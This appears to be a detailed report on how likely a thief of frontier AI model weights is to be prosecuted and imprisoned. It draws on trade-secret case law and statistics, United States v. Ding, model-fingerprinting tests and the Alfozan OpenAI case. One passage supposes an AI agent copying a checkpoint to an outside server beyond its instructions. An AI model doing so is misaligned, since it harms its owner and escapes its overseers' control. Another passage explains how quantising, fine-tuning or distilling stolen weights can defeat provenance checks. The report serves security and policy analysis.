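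The government has won convictions less often in cases with a foreign connection. The same article counts 55 of these since 1997, and its figures imply about 40 convictions, or 73 percent. Trade-secret defendants also seem more willing to go to trial. About a tenth of the early cases did, compared with about 3 percent of all federal defendants in 2024. Twelve trials are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a well-paid engineer with a good lawyer and an arguable defence is probably a harder opponent than the average federal defendant.

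None of these rates includes the cases that prosecutors turned away, which can make a large difference. In September 2024, federal prosecutors finished with 2,106 white-collar suspects whom investigators had referred to them, according to *Historically Low Prosecution of White-Collar Crime Continued in FY 2024*, a report by TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records. They closed 1,461 of those referrals without prosecuting. Of the 645 people they did prosecute, 559 were convicted, which is 87 percent of those prosecuted but only 27 percent of those referred. These figures cover a single month and every kind of fraud, and some of the people whom prosecutors turned away were no doubt innocent. Still, prosecutors who take only strong cases will win most of them, even if many thieves are never prosecuted.

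An invented example shows what this does to the odds. Suppose that owners notice half of all thefts and report a fifth of those they notice. Suppose too that prosecutors charge 31 percent of the people reported, as in the white-collar figures, and convict 90 percent of those, and that 62 percent of the convicted go to prison, as they did in the early cases under the Act. The chance of prison is then

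0.5 × 0.2 × 0.31 × 0.9 × 0.62 ≈ 0.017

or about one in 58. If prosecutors never lost another case, the chance would rise only to 1.9 percent. If companies reported twice as many thefts, it would double.

Thefts of a frontier model's weights would probably lead to prison more often, because the file is large, few people can reach it, and the FBI would take a call from a leading AI company seriously. If, to use invented numbers again, owners noticed 90 percent of such thefts and reported 80 percent of those, and prosecutors charged 80 percent of the people reported, the chance of prison would be about one in three. The entire increase from one in 58 comes from higher rates of detection, reporting and charging, and detection depends mainly on the company's own monitoring.

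### What sentences do convicted thieves get?

Conviction often does not lead to prison. Of the 81 people sentenced under the Act by 2012, 38 percent spent no time in prison. A third of the 81 received probation or supervised release, and a few more were confined at home. The longest sentence, 188 months, went to Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who kept some 250,000 pages of his employers' documents in a storage area under his house. He received it mainly because he was also convicted of failing to register as a foreign agent.

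Lee (2022), in *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities*, argues that the guidelines fail to produce consistent results in this field. His example is the former chief executive of JHL Biotech, who received a year and a day in a case that exceeded 101 million dollars. These are some of the outcomes since the Act came into force:

| Defendant | What the case concerned | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
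| Dongfan Chung | Space shuttle, rocket and aircraft documents | 188 months |
| Joya Williams | Coca-Cola marketing documents and a product sample | 96 months |
| Xiang Dong Yu | Ford design documents | 70 months |
| Chenguang Gong | Blueprints for missile-detection sensors | 46 months |
| John Gibson, Siemens Energy | Competitors' bids for a power plant | 43 months |
| Theodore Fasca, Dominion Energy | The same bids | 37 months |
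| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving car project | 18 months, then a pardon |
| Former head of JHL Biotech | Trade secrets in a case exceeding 101 million dollars | 12 months and a day |

Williams, who offered to sell Coca-Cola's secrets, received the sentence closest to the 120-month maximum for theft of trade secrets. Her sentence was above the recommended guidelines range.

Federal guidelines would recommend a sentence near the top of the scale for someone who stole a frontier model. The guidelines assign each offence a number of levels, which in theft and fraud cases depends mainly on the loss. When proprietary information is stolen, a court may use its development cost as a measure of the loss. In fiscal year 2025, a theft of trade secrets started at level 6, and a loss between 65 and 150 million dollars, a range that includes the reported training cost of GPT-4, added 24 levels.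 For someone with no criminal record, level 30 meant a recommended sentence of 97 to 121 months, and the usual three-level reduction for a prompt guilty plea lowered that to 70 to 87 months. The guidelines are advisory, however, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that judges stayed within the recommended range in 41 percent of theft and fraud cases that year.

Chenguang Gong received a much lighter sentence than the value of the secrets he took might suggest. Gong joined a research company near Los Angeles in January 2023 to manage the design of infrared sensors. Between late March and late April, he transferred more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices, over 1,800 of them after he had accepted a job with one of the company's main competitors. The files included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space. Prosecutors valued the secrets at hundreds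 of millions of dollars and told the court that he had spent years taking American technology to benefit China's military.

He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets, the lighter offence. In November he received a 46-month prison sentence, a $100,000 fine and an order to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison for Stealing*. The prison term was less than two-fifths of the maximum, though the technology was about as sensitive as any a private company holds. He was sentenced more than two and a half years after he copied the files.

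Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of its files before leaving in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. A grand jury indicted him in 2019 on 33 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, calling the theft the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, but let him wait until the pandemic eased before reporting. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

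A pardon is too rare for a thief to plan on. The delay in this case is more important, as four and a half years passed between the downloads and the sentence. Few AI models are still at the frontier after that long, so an insider who expected a similar delay could reasonably assume that the weights would have served their purpose well before any trial.

### Why companies sue instead

Levandowski's prosecution grew out of a civil case. Google's self-driving company, Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017. Within three months, Judge Alsup, who also heard that suit, referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Uber settled in early 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski was indicted a year and a half later.

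Most companies respond to trade-secret theft only with a civil suit. Plaintiffs filed a record 1,500 trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says*, which uses data from the analytics company Lex Machina. That is almost eight times the number of criminal cases that the Committee of 100 found over 25 years. A company can sue without persuading a prosecutor to take an interest. It has to show only that its account is more likely than not, whereas the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The company also controls the suit, so it can settle when it has what it wants.

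The main advantage of a civil suit is speed. On August 28, 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left for a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot Grok to a personal device, tried to cover his tracks and sold about $7 million worth of xAI shares around the same time. Within a week, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had ordered Li to hand over devices and accounts for examination and had temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These were emergency measures, not a finding that the allegations were true. But they came sooner than any criminal court could have punished anyone, and they gave xAI control of the copies and put some distance between Li and a competitor, which is what a company needs first after a theft.

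A civil order does little to restrain a thief who has already sent the file abroad, or one with no assets or career to protect. Civil suits may also weaken the threat of prosecution, because prosecutors may never hear of a theft that a company handles privately, or may feel free not to pursue it. Each company has good reason to choose the quicker civil remedy, but potential thieves then see fewer people go to prison.

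### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both depend on a few advanced manufacturers, especially chipmakers, and treat the loss of chip technology as a national security issue. Their laws are severe, but outcomes in court have often been milder.

The best-known South Korean figures come from the Federation of Korean Industries, a business association. Of 33 first rulings in 2021 under the country's law on industrial technology, 20 were acquittals and nine were suspended sentences. Only two people went to prison. American prosecutors lose far less often, but the comparison is not quite fair. Most American defendants plead guilty, and South Korea has no equivalent system of plea bargaining, so weak cases that an American prosecutor would drop or bargain away can end in acquittal in South Korea.

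The government responded with tougher rules. Sentencing guidelines that took effect in July 2024 raised the recommended maximum to 18 years for leaking "national core technology" abroad, and from nine years to 15 for other industrial technology. In July 2025 an amended law raised the top fine for leaking core technology from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion (roughly $4.5 million). It also made convictions easier by requiring prosecutors to show only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, rather than that this was the defendant's purpose.

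Some recent sentences have been much heavier than those of 2021. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT, although prosecutors had asked for 20. The new guidelines did not apply to him, because they cover only people charged from July 2024 onwards and he was charged that January. Korean judges seem to have begun treating the largest thefts more seriously before the guidelines required it.

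Taiwan publishes unusually clear figures on how often investigations lead to charges, though they cover all intellectual-property crime, not just trade-secret theft. According to the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office (TIPO), prosecutors concluded 5,483 such investigations in 2024. They brought ordinary indictments in 416 and requested summary judgment, a simplified procedure for minor cases, in another 340. Together, these made up 14 percent of the total, down from 16 percent in 2023. Prosecutors decided not to indict in 3,177 investigations, or 58 percent.

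The best-known Taiwanese case moved far faster than that record suggests. In 2025 TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, detected unusual access to files on its new two-nanometre process and went to the authorities. In August prosecutors charged three engineers. Two had worked at TSMC until the investigation, and the third had left for the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. The prosecutors used a national security law, amended in 2022 to protect "core key technologies", and asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years.

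The case went from complaint to indictment in weeks, while Levandowski's took more than two years. The first moved quickly because the owner was monitoring access and chose to report what it found, and because the state regarded the loss as its own. All three conditions would also hold if someone stole a frontier model's weights from a well-run company.

### Have stiffer laws led to stiffer sentences?

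In the United States, Congress has mostly raised fines. In 2012 it considered raising the maximum prison term for economic espionage from 15 to 20 years, but raised only the fines. A 2016 act raised fines for organisations that steal trade secrets and let prosecutors bring racketeering charges based on such thefts. The maximum prison term has not changed since 1996 for the lighter offence of trade-secret theft, which accounts for more than nine in ten of the early cases.

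A higher maximum would probably have changed little. By 2012 no one had received the ten-year maximum for theft of trade secrets, and Gong's 46-month sentence in 2025 was less than half of it. A judge who chooses four years when ten are available has no obvious reason to choose more when the limit is 20. Sentencing guidelines have more influence because they affect ordinary cases. Since 2013 the federal guidelines have added two levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the country, and four if a foreign government was to benefit. Two levels lengthen a typical recommended sentence by about a quarter. It is unknown whether actual sentences for trade-secret theft have grown by a similar amount, because the published tables group the crime with the much larger category of theft and fraud.

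Bloomberg Law predicted in 2012 that heavier penalties would do little without more investigations and prosecutions. The record since then is consistent with that prediction. Notter (2025), in *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide*, writes that the Justice Department has prioritized trade-secret cases for a decade, yet no jury convicted anyone of economic espionage until 2014, 18 years after the Economic Espionage Act passed.

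## Why is the crime hard to prove?

The closest precedent for a theft of model weights is *United States v. Ding*. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied documents about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models. Prosecutors had the files, his personal accounts and a signed statement in which he had misled his employer. A jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, but the judge later acquitted him on seven of them and sentenced him to less than a year in prison.

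### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines and the programs that coordinate them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded this material to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

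Ding copied the contents of Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that the government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. A model with a trillion weights is too large to paste into a notes application, but an insider could similarly disguise its weights file by encrypting, renaming or splitting it.

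About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent that winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned the founders' experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

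Google logged employees' transfers to outside storage, including Ding's, but did not notice his uploads for a year and a half. On December 2, 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it. Six days later he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy, but did not mention the earlier files. Later that month he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

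Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned, around December 29, that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access and searched his network history. Security cameras had also recorded another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight. Google used its logs to reconstruct the theft, but only 19 months after it began.

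### The trial

The case concerned 105 of the documents, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories of trade secret. Three categories covered Google's Tensor Processing Units, chips it designs for AI. Two covered its systems of graphics processors, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. For each category, prosecutors charged one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage.

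Prosecutors argued that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also had plenty of evidence that Ding was dishonest. For example, an FBI agent testified that he had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference.

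According to The Wire China, the defence said that these were personal notes to help Ding remember his work, and that he had planned a company before leaving his job, as is common in Silicon Valley. His lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. They also disputed that the documents were secret. More than 160,000 people could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already disclosed some of the information. A computer scientist from MIT had testified for the government about the value of Google's technology, but the defence's technical expert said that nobody could replicate it from the documents.

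On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on every count after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That was quick for such technical evidence, since the jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets. The lies about the badge and the deleted files were surely easier to judge than the chip designs.

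### Why the judge threw out the espionage verdicts

After a guilty verdict, a federal judge can still acquit if no rational jury could have found every element proved beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The espionage counts also required proof that Ding intended to benefit China's government or a body it controlled, or knew that the theft would do so.

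The evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind came mostly from the autumn of 2023. In November he circulated a presentation citing Chinese national policies on AI. In December he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. A company memo that month described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. But every count in the indictment covered a period ending on April 17, 2023, so the prosecution had to persuade the court that he already had the government in mind months earlier.

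Prosecutors offered two answers at hearings in May and June. First, they argued that Ding could have formed the plan as early as May 2022 and carried it out later. Chhabria called this "too great a leap". They also pointed to the December 2023 download, when evidence of Ding's interest in state customers was much stronger. Chhabria doubted that moving files from a cloud account to a laptop was a new theft, because Ding had already stolen the same information. He also told prosecutors they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

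On August 20, 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. No evidence at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. The judge wrote that, at most, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Courthouse News reported that, before the trial, Chhabria had called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state rather than himself.

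Ding's incompetence also helped him. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the order described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), concludes that timing and even ineptitude can undermine proof that a defendant intended to benefit a foreign government. A disorganized thief is less likely to have had a definite plan, including one to help a state.

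Better drafting might have saved some of the espionage counts. Ding's lawyer said in June that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences" about Ding's intentions at the time of the download. But that would have worked only if the download itself was a crime, which the judge doubted.

The timing problem could be worse with model weights. Ding copied documents for almost a year, which gave prosecutors many dates to search for a motive, but an engineer might copy a checkpoint in one night. If the engineer was already exchanging messages with a foreign official, espionage would be fairly easy to prove. If the engineer took the file first and looked for a buyer later, the theft charge could still succeed, but the espionage charge would face the same objection as in Ding's case.

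### The sentence and the appeals

For the remaining theft counts, Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They argued that Google had lost nothing and that the government could not show he had meant to cause a loss. They also cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started.

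On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today (2026) reports a $25,000 fine in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*. Either fine is small compared with what Google spent on the technology.

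Getting a sentence one day short of a year may have mattered more to Ding than the fine. He is a Chinese national, and under immigration law a theft offence with a sentence of at least one year can count as an aggravated felony, which usually leads to deportation. But someone sentenced to a year and a day may get out of prison earlier, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year.

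MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that overturns a jury's guilty verdict. An appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial, but only if it found that a rational jury could have convicted on the evidence.

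### Jin, Zheng and the foreign government

Ding's case ended much like that of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer whom officers stopped at a Chicago airport in 2007. Jin had also been working for Sun Kaisens, a Chinese telecommunications company that developed products for China's armed forces, and she was carrying both Motorola and Chinese military documents. In 2012, after a trial without a jury, a judge convicted her on three counts of trade secret theft but acquitted her on three of economic espionage because the government had not proved that she meant Motorola's documents to benefit the Chinese state. He sentenced her to four years in prison.

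The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld Jin's conviction in 2013. It rejected her argument that the technology, an ageing mobile phone system, no longer had any value as a secret. That ruling would help prosecutors if someone stole an older AI model that still earned its owner money.

The government did better against Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric in New York State. Zheng hid turbine files inside the code of a photograph of a sunset and emailed it to himself. He and a partner had businesses in China that made turbine parts, and prosecutors alleged that the businesses had support from the Chinese government and dealt with state institutions. In 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction.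 Prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government took part in the scheme, so long as Zheng had the necessary intent or knowledge.

The two courts largely agree on the law, since Chhabria had ruled much the same before Ding's trial. The cases differed in their evidence and in the charge. A conspiracy lasts as long as the agreement behind it, so a jury can consider everything the partners did over that period. Prosecutors charged Ding only with completed thefts and had to prove what he was thinking when he committed them. A conspiracy charge would avoid much of that difficulty if an engineer planned a theft of weights with someone else, but it would not help against someone who acted alone.

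Prosecutors may not get a verdict even when they have a strong interest in winning. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into a trial expected to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. The case concerned DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment.

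### Describing a secret in open court

At a public trial, a prosecutor has to tell the jury what the secret was. A description that is too detailed may give the secret away, while one that is too general may include things that everyone in the industry knows, as Ding's lawyers argued about the material in Google's patents. His indictment describes seven categories, mostly in broad phrases such as design documents for a piece of software, but prosecutors still had to put 105 documents before the jury.

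The Economic Espionage Act requires judges to take the steps needed to keep a trade secret confidential during a case. They can seal documents, limit who sees them and sometimes close the courtroom for part of a witness's testimony. If a judge orders disclosure, the government can appeal without waiting for the verdict. Since 2016 the owner of the secret has also been able to explain under seal why the information should stay confidential. But a defendant has a constitutional right to a public trial and to challenge the evidence, so the defence team usually has to see what the defendant supposedly stole. A company may therefore decide not to report the theft.

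Prosecutors can reduce the problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the defendants had allegedly tried to buy the process for making Taxol, a cancer drug, from an undercover FBI agent. They asked to see the documents so they could show that the process was not really secret. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that these charges depended on what the defendants believed, so the government did not have to prove that a real secret existed. By the same reasoning, the FBI could offer a suspected buyer a worthless file labelled as a frontier model, and prosecutors could charge the buyer with attempting to obtain the real one.

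Weights are easier to protect during a trial than most secrets. A witness can state a model's name, size and training date without revealing any of its weights, whereas an engineer's trick may lose its value as soon as a witness explains it. If the defence wants its own expert to examine the file, for instance to check that it works, the expert could do so on an offline computer in a room that the company controls. The harder disputes would be over the training methods and architecture, which prosecutors may need to discuss to explain why the model was valuable.

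### Showing that the company protected its secret

Ding's lawyers also challenged Google's security. The indictment lists guards, cameras, restricted floors, two-factor logins, confidentiality agreements and staff training. It also describes an alarm that goes off when someone appears to enter an office in one place while logging in from another. The defence pointed to the 160,000 people with access to many of the documents and said that nobody at Google understood the company's system of confidentiality labels.

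The jury sided with Google, and the judge let the theft verdicts stand. A company can therefore meet the legal standard even if many of its employees can open a document and its monitoring misses the copying for months. But another jury might take a stricter view, and according to the indictment, Google had restricted the most sensitive material to people whose work required it.

Even a developer that guarded its weights far more tightly would have to prove its precautions through witnesses, who would describe them to the defendant's lawyers and perhaps to the public. If the developer still uses those precautions, it has reason to keep them secret.

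### Who made the copy?

There was never serious doubt that Ding had copied the documents. The uploads went from his work laptop to accounts he controlled, and the downloaded files were on his own computer. But the badge records alone would have misled Google. They showed his badge being used at the office while he was in China, and Google needed camera footage to find out who had used it.

Logs of access to weights may also fail to show which person copied them. A large training run reads and writes checkpoints automatically, often through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. If ten engineers can use that account, a record that it copied the weights leaves all ten as suspects. Prosecutors would need further evidence to identify one of them, such as a connection from a particular laptop, a payment or a copy of the weights at the suspect's home.

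A defendant could also blame an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An engineer may let an agent run commands under the engineer's own login. If the agent copies a checkpoint to an outside server, the log shows the engineer's name, even if the engineer was asleep and had asked only for a backup. To convict someone of trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly, so the engineer could argue that the agent misunderstood an instruction or that an outsider had tampered with it.

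Whether that defence is plausible would depend on the company's records and where the weights were sent. An agent usually leaves a record of its instructions and actions, and a request to copy the weights to a personal drive would be strong evidence against the person who typed it. An innocent mistake is also unlikely to send a file to an account that the engineer opened under a false name. The crime is harder to prove if the company kept no record of the instructions or gave its agents and employees the same login. Companies could avoid much of this doubt by giving each person and each agent separate credentials.

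### Is it the same model?

Investigators who find a suspicious file have to show that it came from the victim. This is easy if the file is an exact copy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, so the chance that two different files would match by accident is about one in 10^77. The company can hash its own checkpoint, and the FBI can hash the seized file. If the two strings are identical, the files are too, and prosecutors can prove this without showing the weights to the jury.

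Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash, so a thief who quantises the model (rounds its weights), as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model, defeats a hash comparison without trying. An expert could still compare the weights directly, because each rounded weight stays close to the original and no independently trained model would match billions of them. Fine-tuning makes larger changes, and a thief can also rearrange the model's internal parts without affecting what it does. For these cases, researchers have developed statistical tests of origin, often called model fingerprinting.

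One such test needs the weights of both models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues ask whether two models began training from separate sets of random numbers. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so two independently trained models have no reason to line up with each other. A tester can measure how similar the models are, shuffle the units of one model many times and measure the similarity again after each shuffle. The result is

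p = (1 + shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (1 + all shuffles)

If the original order gives a closer match than all 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. If the models were independent, a match that close would occur at most once in a thousand tests. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models, and they still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

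This is strong evidence, but it has two limits. The exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the models were built and trained, and a thief can violate those assumptions by disguising the copy. The researchers designed a second test to withstand such disguises. It reliably identified related models in their experiments but lacks the same mathematical guarantee. Investigators also need the suspect's weights, which may be on a server in another country.

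A test that only queries the suspect model is easier to run but makes more mistakes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, describes a test that checks whether two models' answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 5 to 10 of every 100 models it flagged were not derived from the suspected parent (a precision of 90 to 95 percent), and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 derived models (a recall of 80 to 90 percent). The largest models had four billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3, so the rates might be quite different for a frontier model.

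Federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether an expert may present it to a jury. A method that is wrong about 5 to 10 percent of the accused is far too unreliable to prove guilt by itself. Its results could still help justify a search, and investigators who then obtained the weights could run the more reliable test.

Distillation complicates both methods. A test based on answers may flag a distilled model even though nobody stole a file. A test based on weights should treat the model as independent if its developer trained it from a fresh random start. The weights test therefore helps a jury distinguish a company that copied weights from one that only queried an API. But a careful thief could evade this test by using stolen weights in private to train a new model and then deleting them. The victim would have no record of the queries, and the new model would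 contain none of the original weights. Prosecutors would have to prove the original copying from logs, messages or witnesses.

### Putting a price on the loss

The last difficulty comes after conviction. The recommended sentence rises with the loss, which is hard to measure when the owner still has the file. For someone with no criminal record, the rules of fiscal year 2025 produced these recommendations before any other adjustment:

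| Loss that the court accepts | Offence level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
| More than 250,000 dollars | 18 | 27 to 33 months |
| More than 3.5 million dollars | 24 | 51 to 63 months |
| More than 65 million dollars | 30 | 97 to 121 months |

Ding's lawyers argued for the first row. A court may use the greater of the actual loss and the loss the thief intended. Ding had not sold or used the documents, so the actual loss was hard to determine, and prosecutors needed a theory of how much loss he had intended. His sentence was longer than the zero to six months his lawyers thought correct, but far shorter than the value of Google's technology would have supported.

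Courts do not automatically treat development cost as intended loss. Yihao Pu copied trading software from two financial firms, tried to use it for his own trades and lost about $40,000. The trial judge put the intended loss at roughly $12 million, based on what the software cost to develop. In *United States v. Pu* (2016), the appeals court in Chicago sent the case back. The firms could still use the software, and the judge had not identified evidence that Pu meant to cause a loss of that size.

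Restitution, which repays the victim's provable losses, is usually even smaller. Anthony Levandowski had to pay Waymo $756,499, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and Chenguang Gong had to pay about a tenth as much.

The loss from stolen model weights would depend on what the thief did with them. If someone posted a current frontier model online, the owner could point to lost customers and the loss of the secret itself. If someone sold the file to a competitor, the court could start from the sale price. But if the company caught an engineer with the only stolen copy on a drive at home, it would have lost almost nothing, and prosecutors would have to prove what the engineer had planned to do with the copy. Quick detection protects the company and makes a conviction easier, but it can also shorten the sentence.

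## What happens when the buyer or the escape route is abroad?

A prison sentence matters only if the defendant is there to serve it. US federal courts cannot begin a trial without the defendant, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Crosby v. United States* (1993). If a suspect leaves the country before the FBI makes an arrest, prosecutors can file an indictment and wait, sometimes for decades. The estimate of a thief's risk must therefore also include the chance that the authorities ever take the thief into custody. With the invented figures used earlier for a closely watched frontier model, the chance of prison was about one in three. If half the people charged were never taken into custody, it would fall to about one in six.

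The United States usually needs an extradition treaty to get a suspect back. It has treaties with more than a hundred countries, but not with China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, and Chinese and Russian law also forbid extraditing the country's own citizens. A fugitive who reaches one of these places still loses any career in the United States and risks arrest when travelling to a country that would extradite them. That is a large loss for someone who has settled in California, but it may be very small for an engineer who already planned to go home and has a job waiting there.

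Several of the best-known defendants came close to getting away. Officers stopped Hanjuan Jin, the Motorola engineer, as she was about to board a flight to Beijing, and the FBI searched Linwei Ding's home the day before his flight. Court records are bound to contain more near misses than successful escapes, since a thief whom nobody suspected until after the flight may never appear in them. Even when officers stop an engineer at the airport, the weights may already be abroad, because the engineer can send them over the internet and travel with nothing incriminating.

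### The OpenAI engineer with a one-way ticket

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, was also a few days from leaving. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not yet proved any of their allegations.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, someone installed the recorder, whose contents were encrypted, around September 28, 2026, and staff found it behind the television two days later. The complaint alleges that Alfozan was not authorized to enter the executive conference room, where meetings often covered unpublished research and product plans, and that cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that a second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on October 5. Investigators also say that he used his wife's chatbot account to research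 how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for theft of trade secrets, but the charge is much easier to prove. It covers the attempt to listen, so prosecutors don't have to identify a secret that he took. That would have been hard in October, when they had not publicly said what the device had captured or whether anyone had decrypted it.

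On October 8 prosecutors asked the court to keep the case sealed, arguing that Alfozan had the means to flee and would have reason to if he learned of it. The FBI arrested him the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His wife and baby son left the day after the arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for, according to a prosecution memo described in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The memo also alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in the kingdom. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, which by itself is as consistent with considering a job offer as with spying.

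His lawyers said he had bought the ticket more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave with his family. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* that he was willing to put up nearly everything he owned, about $1 million.

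The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles made that offer less persuasive by writing that it would cover Alfozan's entire bond. Bail deters defendants from fleeing because they would lose money, and that deterrent disappears if a government will repay them. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the consulate's offer would stand even at $10 million and said it seemed like "a blank check". On October 19 he ordered Alfozan held until trial.

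In November prosecutors added the allegations of Dropbox uploads, photographed files and Saudi government ties that Moon reported. In its motion for release, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was over.

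Judge Tse changed his mind on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and an order not to leave Northern California. Alfozan had to pay half of the bond and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The friends would be liable for their share if he fled. Prosecutors asked the next day for him to be returned to custody, and a judge was due to hear them on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

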